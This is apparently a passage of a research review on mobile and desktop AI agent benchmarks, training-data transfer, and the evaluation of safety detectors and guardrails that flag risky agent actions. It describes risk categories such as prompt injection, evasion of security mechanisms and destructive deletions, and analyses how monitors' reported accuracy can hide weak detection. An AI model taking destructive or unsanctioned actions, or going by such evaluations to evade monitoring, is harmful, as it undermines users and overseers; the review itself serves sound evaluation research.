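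To produce traces that resemble everyday workflows, MobileRisk takes instructions from AndroidWorld, AndroidControl and OS-Genesis and modifies them to fit ten categories of risk. An agent based on GPT-4o attempted the tasks. Annotators then removed traces that were incomplete, contained personal information or had unsafe behaviour they couldn't clearly define, which left about 18% of the traces. Removing the unclear cases probably makes the dataset easier to label than real use, where there are many of them.

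People contributed to some of the surviving traces. When an agent stopped early or got stuck, an annotator finished the task. Some apps would not run properly on an emulator, so people recorded traces for them on physical phones. Of the 102 safe traces, 51 are corrected versions of unsafe traces, made by annotators. These pairs are a demanding test for a safety detector because it can't succeed by treating every trace that involves a bank as dangerous. But a single trace may include both an agent's mistakes and a person's corrections.

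The published percentages imply these counts for the unsafe half:

| Risk category | Traces |
|---|---|
| Over-automation | 19 |
| Privacy violations | 18 |
| Legal and compliance issues | 15 |
| Destructive actions | 13 |
| Malicious use | 10 |
| Harmful content | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 6 |
| Resource abuse | 6 |
| Interference from deceptive screens | 5 |
| Evasion of security mechanisms | 4 |

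Sun and colleagues attribute malicious use, harmful content and prompt injection to the user's side, so the agent is at fault in the other 80 of the 102 unsafe traces. The categories are broad, however. Their example of a privacy violation is an agent that opens an account page containing identity details when asked to check contact information. WebGuard's annotators would probably label the same tap safe because it only opens another page. MobileRisk also has only 13 destructive traces, too few to support finer distinctions, such as between deleting files and deleting accounts.

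Two people independently relabelled a random fifth of MobileRisk, about 41 traces, as safe or unsafe. Their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each person labelled about half the traces unsafe, they agreed on roughly 89% of them. Zhang and colleagues report higher agreement, 95.0%, for impact levels, but their figure may include many easy cases from the older datasets.

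Published size comparisons between risk datasets can also mislead. WebGuard's overview lists Zhang and colleagues' dataset as having 1,439 labelled cases from 97 apps, but most of those cases are samples from AndroidControl and MoTIF, and only 209 usable traces came from the 97 apps. The same overview lists 87 tasks for MobileSafetyBench and the OS-Sentinel paper lists 80, whereas Lee and colleagues now describe 250. MobileRisk, with 204 traces, is more than twice as large as MobileSafetyBench if the count is 80, but smaller if it is 250.

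### What deployed agents do

None of these datasets records what agents do for paying customers. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy provides some evidence of this, drawing on the company's coding tool, Claude Code, and its public API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude. The API analysis used 998,481 tool calls, according to figure captions reproduced by MarketNews.

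Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API tool calls, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each account for only a few percent, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*.

This complicates the criticism that benchmarks concentrate too much on programming. The concentration looks badly skewed compared with US employment, but much more reasonable compared with what Anthropic's customers currently use agents for. The right comparison depends on whether a benchmark should measure current use or guide development towards work that agents don't yet do. Current use may itself be partly a result of the benchmarks, if developers improved agents most at the tasks they could easily test.

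The Decoder's headline overstates this, though. Half of the calls fall outside software engineering, and coding's share of calls may differ from its share of tasks. A coding agent may read dozens of files and run tests repeatedly, whereas an agent that answers a customer might need only a few calls. If coding tasks use ten times as many calls as other tasks, then coding's half of the calls comes from only one task in 11. The real ratio is unknown because Anthropic can't link API calls into tasks.

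Claude rated single calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged each rating over groups of similar tasks. Only a few groups combine high risk with high autonomy. According to the captions, Anthropic validated these estimates against internal data "where possible".

Averages can also hide rare high-risk calls. If a group contains 990 calls rated 1 and ten rated 9, its average is 1.08, almost the lowest possible score. To protect privacy, Anthropic also leaves out groups with too few calls or too few customers, which could remove unusual activities, including some dangerous ones. Developers who build on an API are not typical phone users, and they may keep an agent away from actions they don't trust it with. A low average could therefore reflect developers' caution as much as the nature of the work.

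Even a reliable rate per action wouldn't give the rate per task. If a share r of actions is risky, and risky actions occur independently, the share of n-action tasks with at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 0.5% of actions were risky, about 10% of tasks with 20 actions and 63% of tasks with 200 would include at least one risky action. Risky actions probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower both figures. Task length still makes a large difference, and tasks may be getting longer. TechRadar reports that Claude Code was working on its own for over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier, though in Anthropic's summary that figure is for the longest-running sessions. The risk per session could rise considerably even if the risk per call stayed the same.

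A later Anthropic analysis uses whole sessions as its unit. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. All of them come from one coding tool, so they can't fill the gaps in coverage of consumer activities. They do show that a mix of tasks can change quickly. Over those seven months, the estimated value of a typical task, based on comparisons with freelance job postings, rose by about 25%, so a dataset that matched real use in October could already have been somewhat out of date by April.

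## Do agents trained on one kind of data succeed on another?

Training on data from one source helps agents on tests from another, but the gain usually shrinks when the apps, tasks or wording change. Nearly all the evidence concerns everyday tasks, and none of the main experiments reports scores by impact level.

### Training and testing on AndroidControl

In 2024, Li and colleagues used AndroidControl to measure how much additional training data helps. They took PaLM 2S, a small Google language model, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on between 5 and 13,604 human demonstrations. The model read each screen as a list of elements, without the screenshot. They measured its step accuracy on the in-domain test and on three out-of-domain tests.

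The table shows results for high-level instructions, where the model receives only the overall goal.

| Training traces | In-domain | Unseen apps | Unseen tasks | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 26.4% | 25.1% |
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.4% | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 50.2% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 57.4% |

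With 100 traces, the model did about equally well on all four tests. With the full training set, it scored 11 to 13 points higher in-domain than on the three out-of-domain tests. The added traces raised its score by 27.5 points in-domain but only 15 to 17 points out-of-domain, so a little over half of the gain carried over. The three out-of-domain results aren't independent confirmations of this, because the tests share some traces.

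Training more parameters also helped only on familiar material. Li and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. When they enlarged that set and trained on all the data, in-domain accuracy rose from 65.5% to 70.8%, but accuracy on unseen categories fell from 58.2% to 57.4%, and the other two out-of-domain scores hardly changed.

The model did better with low-level instructions, where it also received the annotator's note for the current step, such as "set the hours to 6". Trained on all the data, it scored 83.2% in-domain and 76.8% on unseen categories. Finding the right button for a described step seems to carry over to new apps more easily than working out the next step.

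These gaps may understate the loss, because the in-domain test gives the model more wrong elements to choose from. Its screens have about 222 elements on average, compared with about 185 in the other tests. With only 100 training traces, the model scored 3.2 points higher on low-level steps in unseen categories than in-domain. With all the data, it scored 6.4 points lower, a change of almost 10 points.

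### From steps to whole tasks

If steps are independent and the agent can't recover from a mistake, the high-level scores imply these completion rates for a five-step task:

in-domain: 0.708⁵ ≈ 18%

unseen categories: 0.574⁵ ≈ 6%

The 13-point gap per step becomes a threefold difference in completed tasks. Li and colleagues also found that, across the full test set, the model got every step right in 21.3% of five-step tasks but only 7.6% of six-step tasks, with step accuracy between 64% and 71%. If steps were independent, we would expect 11% to 18% for five steps and 7% to 13% for six, so the formula gives little more than the right order of magnitude.

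It isn't exact partly because some steps are much harder than others. The researchers added a final step to every trace, in which the agent must declare the task finished or impossible. On high-level instructions, the model did so only 38.6% of the time. It scrolled instead 30.7% of the time and tapped 16.0% of the time. Unlike an unnecessary scroll, an unnecessary tap might cause harm, for example after a completed payment.

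### How many demonstrations would be enough?

Step accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of training traces. Each tenfold increase in high-level data added about 13 points in-domain and about 9 out of domain. Li and colleagues extended these trends to estimate how many demonstrations the model would need to get 99% of steps right. They chose 99% because a model that accurate would complete 95% of five-step tasks.

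| Target | In-domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of low-level steps | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of high-level steps | 1 million | 60 million |
| 99% of high-level steps | 2 million | 150 million |

The paper's conclusion gives 1 million traces for the top left cell, but the body gives 500,000. A line fitted to the published step accuracies reaches 95% at about 470,000 traces, so the figure in the body is probably right.

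The AndroidControl project took 20 annotators a year, and collecting 150 million demonstrations would mean repeating it almost 10,000 times. Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that more demonstrations alone might never make an agent reliable on unfamiliar high-level tasks.

The exact numbers are less reliable than that conclusion. The estimate of 150 million is about 11,000 times the size of the largest training set tested. The fitted lines also combine two training settings, because only runs with 1,000 or more traces used the larger set of LoRA parameters. Using the smaller set throughout and refitting the in-domain line raises the estimate for 95% of high-level steps from about 1 million to about 6 million.

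The estimates also apply to a single model, and newer models perform much better even without extra training. In *OpenMobile*, Cheng and colleagues tested two openly released Qwen models on AndroidWorld, where agents must complete whole tasks on an emulated phone. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 25.5% of tasks and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B completed 47.6%. After training on the same 2,800 or so synthesised tasks, they completed 51.7% and 64.7%.

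Changing the starting model therefore added 13 points without extra traces, more than increasing model size did. A version of the older model with about ten times as many parameters reached 59.3% after the same training, less than the newer small model.

None of these scores is close to the 95% completion that Li and colleagues had in mind, and step accuracy on recordings can't be compared directly with task success on a running phone. But training on a few thousand well-chosen traces now achieves far more than a projection from PaLM 2S would suggest. "Out-of-domain" has also become harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a newer model has already seen similar apps, or even AndroidControl itself, which has been public since 2024, unless the model's developer publishes the training data.

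### From recordings to a running phone

AndroidControl's out-of-domain tests share its annotators and collection rules, so they differ from its training data much less than AndroidWorld does. In *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on AndroidControl and tested it on 80 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. They excluded tasks such as question answering, which made the remaining set harder overall. The model completed 22.1% of these tasks.

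Papoudakis and colleagues describe several differences between AndroidControl and AndroidWorld. Almost none of AndroidWorld's apps appear in AndroidControl. AndroidControl's goals are wordy, while AndroidWorld's are closer to short commands. Long presses make up only 0.2% of AndroidControl's training actions, but AndroidWorld tasks regularly require them, for example to clear a text field.

The model in Li and colleagues' experiment already did poorly on long presses in AndroidControl's own tests. Given a high-level instruction, it chose to long-press in 71.4% of the steps that called for it, and then picked the right element 60.0% of the time, so it got both right in about 43% of those steps. This weakness could affect consequential actions, since people often long-press to select messages or files for deletion.

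Papoudakis and colleagues then trained the model in AndroidWorld using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes successful choices more likely.

| AndroidWorld tasks | After AndroidControl only | After practice in AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38.9% | 68.5% |
| Medium | 9.5% | 40.5% |
| Hard | 4.2% | 16.6% |
| All 80 | 22.1% | 51.3% |

Part of the 29-point gain comes from the new training algorithm, so not all of it can be counted as performance lost in the shift from one dataset to the other. Three other reinforcement learning methods, starting from the same fine-tuned model, reached only 28.3% to 38.8%. The 51.3% score is also an in-domain result, because the model was trained and tested in the same environment.

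The initial 22.1% on a running phone reflects both unfamiliar apps and accumulated mistakes, and the mistakes may matter more. Even on familiar material, an agent that gets 70.8% of steps right would complete only 18% of five-step tasks. Separating the two effects would require a running version of AndroidControl's own tasks, so that the same agent could attempt whole tasks in both settings.

Agents acting on their own also make a different mix of mistakes from that found in training data. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, collected 1,500 traces from 12 agents working on desktop tasks and compared their mistakes with those in three training datasets, including human demonstrations. The mistakes in the training data were mostly low-level slips or typical human errors that were visible at once. The agents more often misread a situation or made a bad plan,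 and some of these errors became noticeable only several steps later.

Bu and colleagues measured recovery by having agents take over tasks that had already gone wrong, either immediately after the mistake or one, three or five steps later. Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the stronger models, completed the task in 55.1% of cases when it took over immediately, but in only 33.5% when it took over five steps later. An agent that has opened the wrong customer's account may also recover more easily before it starts editing the record.

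They then generated training data with delayed mistakes and recoveries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 5.1% of these tasks when it took over immediately and 1.3% after five further steps. Their fine-tuned version completed 43.5% and 26.7%. The researchers designed both the training data and the test around the same kinds of error, so this large gain doesn't show how the agent would handle errors they hadn't thought of. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

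### Human and machine-synthesised data at equal size

A comparison of data sources should at least use the same number of traces and the same starting model. Sun and colleagues made two such comparisons for OS-Genesis.

One comparison, mentioned earlier, varied only the instructions. GPT-4o's attempts at 500 human-written tasks were worse training data than 500 OS-Genesis traces. Sun and colleagues suggest that the old tasks fit the current state of an app poorly and that GPT-4o may have misunderstood what the annotators wanted.

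The other comparison used 1,000 human demonstrations from AndroidControl, in which people supplied both the instructions and the actions. Agents trained on 1,000 OS-Genesis traces had a lower average success rate than agents trained on these demonstrations, but it was more than 80% as high.

Together, the results suggest that much of the value of a human demonstration comes from the match between the task and the actions. When an annotator records a task, the instruction fits the app's current state, and the annotator knows what the instruction means. Both advantages can be lost when a model later attempts the same instruction in another copy of the app.

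The 80% figure is an average, and each data source has tests that favour it. The human traces came from AndroidControl, so they share its apps, wording and annotators. OS-Genesis covered only 20 of AndroidControl's 833 apps, but it generated its phone traces in an environment built on AndroidWorld. If human data does better on AndroidControl and synthesised data does better on AndroidWorld, the two sources' averages could be close even though neither transfers well.

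OS-Genesis data transferred to some extent. The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-7B, which Sun and colleagues trained on 1,000 traces from either OS-Genesis or the older task-first method.

| Training data | AndroidWorld | AndroidControl, high-level | AndroidControl, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 28.9% | 46.4% |
| Task-first traces | 6.3% | 38.8% | 71.3% |
| OS-Genesis traces | 17.4% | 44.5% | 74.2% |

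On low-level instructions, training on either set of traces produced most of the improvement. The model was probably learning to express its actions in the required format, which it could learn from almost any traces. The choice of method mattered more for high-level instructions, and most on AndroidWorld.

An agent's average score can rise while its score on one kind of task falls. On WebArena's websites, OS-Genesis training raised the same model's overall success from 7.5% to 10.8%, but its score on shopping tasks fell from 12.5% to 7.1%. The percentages imply a drop from about seven completed shopping tasks to four, which could be chance. Anyone planning to use the agent for shopping would want a larger test before relying on the overall gain.

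Sun and colleagues also compared how varied the data were, measuring how much instructions differed from one another in meaning and doing the same for steps. Human instructions were highly varied, but the steps people took were less so. The researchers suggest that people rely on a few familiar actions. Another possible explanation is that AndroidControl's annotators had to avoid unnecessary actions. A dataset of people's unscripted phone use might contain more varied steps.

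More recent results suggest that the distinction between human and synthesised data is too coarse. Cheng and colleagues trained agents on 1,500 traces from each of several synthesis methods and tested them on AndroidWorld. Agents trained on OpenMobile's traces scored 48.3%, and those trained on OS-Genesis's scored 34.1%, or about 71% of that. The gap between these two synthesis methods was larger than the gap between OS-Genesis and human data in the earlier comparison, although the starting models and tests differed.

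The same paper argues that agents trained on public human datasets such as AndroidControl tend to plateau at around 30% on AndroidWorld. OpenMobile's smaller model reached 51.7%, but the comparison isn't equal because OpenMobile's traces came from a stronger and newer expert model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also wrote out the reasoning for each step. The traces were also collected in AndroidWorld's own 20 apps, which may have helped considerably.

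### One agent on three benchmarks

Besides AndroidWorld, Cheng and colleagues tested their agents on AndroidLab, which has 138 tasks in nine apps, and MobileWorld, which has longer tasks that often span several apps. From MobileWorld, they used only the tasks that an agent can complete through the screen alone. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after OpenMobile training, and for ScaleCUA-7B, an agent that other researchers trained from the same model family.

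| Benchmark | Before | After OpenMobile | Gain | ScaleCUA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 25.5% | 51.7% | 26.2 points | 27.2% |
| AndroidLab | 10.6% | 22.7% | 12.1 points | 30.0% |
| MobileWorld | 7.7% | 14.8% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

In percentage points, the gain on AndroidWorld is more than twice the gain on AndroidLab and almost four times the gain on MobileWorld, which suggests that training helped most on the benchmark closest to the training data. Measured as ratios, the gains show almost no loss in transfer, because the success rate roughly doubled on all three benchmarks. Neither measure is obviously right, since it is unclear whether going from 10% to 20% is as hard as going from 25% to 50%.

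Qwen3-VL-8B, the larger starting model, gained 17.1 points on AndroidWorld, 8.0 on AndroidLab and 8.3 on MobileWorld. Relative to its starting score, however, it improved most on MobileWorld, where it had started lowest, so these results don't settle whether agents trained on one kind of data succeed on another.

The comparison with ScaleCUA is harder to explain away. OpenMobile's agent was 24.5 points better on AndroidWorld and 7.3 points worse on AndroidLab, so the order of the two agents depends on the test. Suppose a user's tasks were a mixture of the two benchmarks, with a share w from AndroidWorld. OpenMobile's agent would be better overall only if

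24.5w > 7.3(1 − w)

which means w must exceed about 23%. A developer who looked only at AndroidWorld would pick the wrong agent for a user below that share.

OpenMobile's agent may trail ScaleCUA on AndroidLab partly because it is less consistent. Cheng and colleagues ran each benchmark three times, and OpenMobile's agent completed 37.0% of AndroidLab tasks at least once, compared with 37.7% for ScaleCUA. The two could complete almost the same number of tasks, but ScaleCUA did so more dependably. Dependability matters for consequential actions such as bank transfers, which a user can't always retry.

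### Broad coverage or familiar apps?

Cheng and colleagues didn't use AndroidWorld's test instructions to generate their data. But the synthetic and test instructions came from the same apps, so the team checked whether the generator had reproduced the test by accident. They converted each instruction into a numerical representation of its meaning and compared the two sets, with a similarity of 1 meaning a complete match. Only 3.5% of the synthetic instructions had a similarity above 0.7 to any test instruction.

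That percentage describes the training data, but the overlap is much greater when measured as a share of the test tasks. The researchers list the closest synthetic instruction for each of the 116 test tasks, and in 42 cases (36%) the similarity is above 0.7. A small number of training examples can resemble a large part of the test, especially when several test tasks are variations on one request.

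Some of the matches are very close. In one test task, the agent must delete three recipes, including a Thai peanut noodle salad, and in a training task it must delete the same salad from the same recipe app. Another test task and its matching training task both involve deleting a taxi fare from the same expenses app. Shared recipe names and song titles suggest that the apps already held some of the benchmark's sample content when the pipeline explored them.

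The 0.7 cut-off also misses some near-duplicates. Two instructions to create a contact, each naming a different person, have a similarity score of only 0.527, though the steps are practically identical. Sentence similarity is therefore an imperfect guide to whether an agent has practised a task.

The removal experiment is better evidence because it measures the effect on the trained agent. Cheng and colleagues removed the synthetic instructions most similar to the test, retrained the agent and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Removing the closest 10%, about 280 instructions, made little difference. Only 3.5% were above the cut-off, so near-copies of the test can't explain most of the gain. Removing the closest 40% made the agent perform markedly worse than removing 40% at random.

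Cheng and colleagues attribute that loss to functions missing from the training data. They had a language model break each test task into small functions, such as setting an event's date, and checked which ones the training instructions covered. Agents did better on tasks with more of their functions covered. This would mean that OpenMobile works because its data cover so much of what the apps can do, and that removing 40% of the data leaves gaps.

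The other reading is that the agent benefits from knowing these particular apps, such as where to find the search tool in the notes app or how to set a repeating event in the calendar app. Removing 10% of the instructions leaves plenty of practice in the same apps, while removing the closest 40% takes away practice on the screens used in the test. The correlation with coverage also fits this reading, because coverage is measured by counting functions of the apps in the test.

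The gains on AndroidLab and MobileWorld show that familiarity with AndroidWorld's apps can't explain all of the improvement, but they don't show how much of the 26.2 points came from that familiarity. Those benchmarks also differ from AndroidWorld in difficulty and task length, so the smaller gains there could have several causes.

A crossed experiment could separate the readings. Researchers would split AndroidWorld's 20 apps into groups A and B, generate equally many traces in each, train one agent per group and test both agents on both groups. Write s(A, B) for the success rate of the agent trained on A and tested on B. The home advantage is then

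h = ½ × [s(A, A) − s(B, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B)]

If each agent scored 52% on its own apps and 40% on the others, h would be 12 points. Both agents are tested on the same tasks, so any difference in difficulty between the groups cancels out. But with only 116 tasks, a 12-point difference on one half is about seven tasks, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several splits.

Researchers already commonly test agents on apps absent from their training data, as in AndroidControl's unseen-app test and Fan and colleagues' test traces for SEE. But a new app usually brings new functions too. To separate the effect of familiarity with the apps from that of covering their functions, a third agent could train on different apps that offer the same functions, such as another calendar and another notes app. Results nearly as good as those of an agent trained on the test's own apps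 would point to coverage of functions as the better explanation, while results no better than those of an agent trained on unrelated apps would point to familiarity.

Researchers could also keep the same apps but hold out one function, such as deletion, which 20 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks require. They could remove every deletion task from OpenMobile's training data, train an agent on the rest, and measure how often it deletes the right item and nothing else on those 20 tasks. This would directly test whether practice on harmless tasks prepares an agent for a more consequential one, without using anyone's real account.

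## What can a test show when risky actions are rare, or deliberately common?

An agent that can delete the right file also has to recognise when a deletion needs the user's approval. Zhang and colleagues tested this ability by asking five models to rate the impact of recorded actions, and the best result was 58.37% accuracy. A program that always answered "moderate" would have scored 49.3% on the same traces, and one that always answered "minimal" would score 92.2% on the AndroidControl sample. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common each impact level is in the test data.

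### Scores from a constant answer

The models tested belong to an earlier generation, so their scores are now useful mainly as an example of how to read such tests. They were two versions of GPT-4 (one text-only and one that reads screenshots), Gemini 1.5 Flash, MM1.5, and Ferret-UI, a model trained to understand app screens. The first prompt asked only for the impact level. The second added the taxonomy of impacts, the third added labelled examples, and the fourth added step-by-step reasoning to the examples.

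| Model | Plain request | Taxonomy | Examples | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text only | 32.54% | 44.50% | 44.02% | 55.50% |
| GPT-4 with screenshots | 25.84% | 51.20% | 49.28% | 58.37% |
| MM1.5 | 34.93% | 46.41% | 49.76% | 45.93% |
| Ferret-UI | 13.88% | 46.41% | 47.85% | 46.89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.98% | 43.06% | 47.37% | 55.02% |

Only six of the 20 combinations did better than always answering "moderate"; one tied and 13 did worse. The best combination got 122 of the 209 elicited traces right, 19 more than always answering "moderate" would. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 52% to 65%, so its answers probably used some information from the screens, although chance is likely to have slightly inflated the best of 20 results.

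The researchers left AndroidControl and MoTIF out of this test because almost all of their traces have minimal impact. That was sensible, because a model that always answered "minimal impact" would be right about almost every trace.

| Constant answer | Elicited traces | AndroidControl sample | MoTIF sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimal" | 26.8% | 92.2% | 98.1% |
| "Moderate" | 49.3% | At most 7.8% | At most 1.9% |

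A model that rated four out of five actions correctly at every impact level would score 80% on all three datasets. On the two older ones, a program that always answers "minimal" would score higher, even though it would never warn anyone.

The same problem may affect the scores for individual categories in the taxonomy, because the researchers pooled all three datasets to calculate them. Once they had examples to follow, most of the models scored around 85% on an action's impact on other people. MM1.5 scored exactly 84.92% with two different prompts, as one would expect if it gave nearly the same answer every time. A model could get this score without understanding the screen if about 85% of the pooled traces have no effect on other people. That share is plausible, since most of the traces are browsing. The paper doesn't publish how often each label occurs within a category, so this is only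 a suspicion.

Tests of newer models need the same check. *WebGuard* tested whether models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could label actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Always answering "low-risk" would score about 46% on the whole dataset. One of its test sets has 143 actions from low-traffic websites, and the published results imply that 50 of these are high-risk, 70 low-risk and 23 safe. In one version of the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 70 actions correctly, the same number as always answering "low-risk" would. But Claude caught 24 of the 50 high-risk actions, and always answering "low-risk" would catch none.

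Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ widely in how many high-risk actions they catch. On 1,669 actions from social and entertainment websites, o3 scored 68.1% in one version of the test, and a small model fine-tuned on WebGuard's training data scored 68.4%. The small model caught 76.5% of the high-risk actions, compared with 32.4% for o3, which did better on low-risk actions.

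A more recent test, *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), evaluated guardrails, programs that check an agent's proposed action before it runs. The guardrail had to label each of 324 desktop actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 79.9%, GPT-5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%. All three look much better than always answering "unsafe", which would score 39.5%.

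The results look different when split by how the researchers obtained the actions. The 83.0% for Gemini below is calculated from its overall score and its scores in the other groups.

| Origin of the actions | Number | Most common label | Constant answer | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary desktop tasks | 49 | Allowed | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| A model proposed a new task midway | 112 | Unrelated | 83.0% | 83.0% | 45.5% |
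| A model proposed an unsafe task midway | 105 | Unsafe | 83.8% | 83.8% | 74.3% |
| Tasks with a hazard added to the computer | 58 | Allowed | 53.4% | 50.0% | 56.9% |

Gemini does no better in any group than always choosing that group's most common label. Its detailed scores match those of a guardrail that labelled every action in the second group "unrelated" and every action in the third "unsafe". Gemini isn't told where an action came from, so it can't follow this rule directly. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview also proposed the actions in those two groups, and it may have recognised the kind of proposal without weighing the harm. The 79.9% is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment about risk than it first appears.

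Some papers report an F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of risky cases that the detector catches. A model that always gives the same answer can score well on F1 too. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict from the early steps of a written scenario whether it will end in an unethical action. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas and beat a larger Qwen model and three purpose-built safety models. A model that always predicts an unethical action would get exactly this score if half the scenarios ended in one. If only 7.8% did, it would score about 0.14.

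### When most warnings are false

Suppose a hypothetical detector has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of consequential traces, and 80% specificity, meaning that it leaves 80% of harmless traces alone. (Sensitivity is another name for recall.) If a share π of all traces is consequential, then

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

The table applies this to 1,000 traces from each of the three datasets.

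| | Elicited traces | AndroidControl rate | MoTIF rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential traces | 732 | 78 | 19 |
| Correct warnings | 586 | 62 | 15 |
| False warnings | 54 | 184 | 196 |
| Precision | 91.6% | 25.3% | 7.0% |

The detector is equally good in every column. On the elicited traces, nearly every warning would be correct. At MoTIF's rate, about 13 of every 14 warnings would be false, because the detector has many more harmless traces to flag by mistake. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula to report precision when attacks make up 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of cases, which is much more useful than a single figure from a balanced test.

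Results from a real detector look worse. According to *SeerGuard* (2026), GPT-5.1 had 71.4% precision and 58.8% recall on MobileRisk, the phone dataset in which half the traces are unsafe. This implies that it flagged 60 of the 102 unsafe traces and 24 of the 102 safe ones, so its specificity was about 76%. If only 2% of traces were unsafe and its recall and specificity stayed the same, its precision would be about 5%.

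A detector can have high precision simply because most of the runs in the test failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a detector of failed agent runs, but 144 of the 165 runs had failed, and the paper warns that no real deployment has such a high failure rate. In its main setting, the detector flags about 10% of successful runs. If only 5% of runs failed, its precision would be about 34%, even if it caught every failure.

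False warnings also accumulate when a detector checks many things at once. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested classifiers that compare each action of a coding agent with 23 rules, such as "permanently deletes data". With a one-sentence definition of each rule, eight models caught 85% to 90% of the hazards and made a false match in only 1.2% to 2.7% of the cases where a rule didn't apply. But they interrupted 12% to 32% of the harmless actions, because one false match is enough to interrupt an action. If the errors were independent, the models would have interrupted 24% to 47% of harmless actions (1 − (1 − f)²³, where f is the false-match rate), so the false matches evidently tended to fall on the same actions.

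For a model called Jev 1.14, adding examples and counterexamples to the rules reduced interrupted actions from 77 to 12 out of 252 and raised recall from 89.3% to 98.2%. Beno's company sells the product that these classifiers serve, and the test used synthetic actions, so the exact figures may not hold for its customers. Any detector of this kind would have different rates per rule and per action.

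Beno summarises detection with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 0.6 for the hypothetical detector in all three columns of the table because it doesn't depend directly on the base rate. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but users can't tell from it how many interruptions to expect. It also gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed hazards and a percentage point of false alarms. Three unnecessary requests for every useful one might be acceptable for bank transfers, but people would probably turn the detector off if it interrupted them that often while they added items to a shopping list.

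### Obvious cases and subtle ones

These calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed while the base rate changes. In practice, both could change too, because the risky cases in an enriched test set may be easier to recognise than those in ordinary use. Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with first reporting it in 1978, when they observed that a diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity could vary with disease severity and other patient characteristics.

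Research on whether trained police officers can recognise drug-impaired drivers provides a close parallel. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews this research. In one laboratory study, officers were less accurate at spotting people given a lower dose of the same drug, and the headline results came from high doses. Another study included only drivers whom police had already arrested and whose impairment was apparent in a quick examination. Neither study could show how well officers would recognise mild impairment at the roadside.

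Participants in the phone study selected cases in a similar way. They could record an action only if they noticed that it might be consequential, and they had to produce the impact during the session. Someone looking for consequential actions is more likely to think of deleting an account than of changing a sharing setting that will expose next year's photos. A model that recognises the first kind of action may well miss the second, so its sensitivity on elicited traces could be higher than its sensitivity in ordinary use.

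The test could underestimate specificity, however. The 56 elicited traces with minimal impact came from people who were trying to find something consequential, so they probably resemble consequential actions more than a search for shoes does. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing an empty calculator history as significant. Ordinary phone use contains far more searches, which should be easier to recognise as harmless.

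Medical tests usually change in the same two directions. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, write that a test developed where a disease is common will usually have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. These changes have opposite effects on precision. Suppose the hypothetical detector catches 90% of obvious risky actions and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of the risky actions in the test are obvious, its sensitivity is 80%. If only 30% are obvious in ordinary use, its sensitivity falls to 55%, and its precision at AndroidControl's rate falls from 25.3% to about 19%. But if its specificity also rises from 80% to 90%, its precision rises to about 32%. The user would then see fewer false warnings, but the detector would miss 45% of the risky actions.

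OSGuard hints at how large the drop in sensitivity could be. The published scores imply that Gemini caught all 88 unsafe actions in the group where a model had proposed an unsafe task, but at most about two of the 40 in the other groups. In one of those other groups, the instruction stays harmless and the danger depends on what is already on the computer. For example, the user asks to clear their YouTube history, and the researchers add other browsing history that the agent should preserve. The comparison is hard to interpret because Gemini helped propose some of the actions. I would not be surprised if a cleaner experiment found a smaller gap.

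No study covered here has tested the same detector on both elicited traces and consequential actions from ordinary phone use, so the size of the effect for phone agents is unknown. Raters could at least grade how obvious each risky trace is, and researchers could then report sensitivity for each grade.

### How much can a few risky cases prove?

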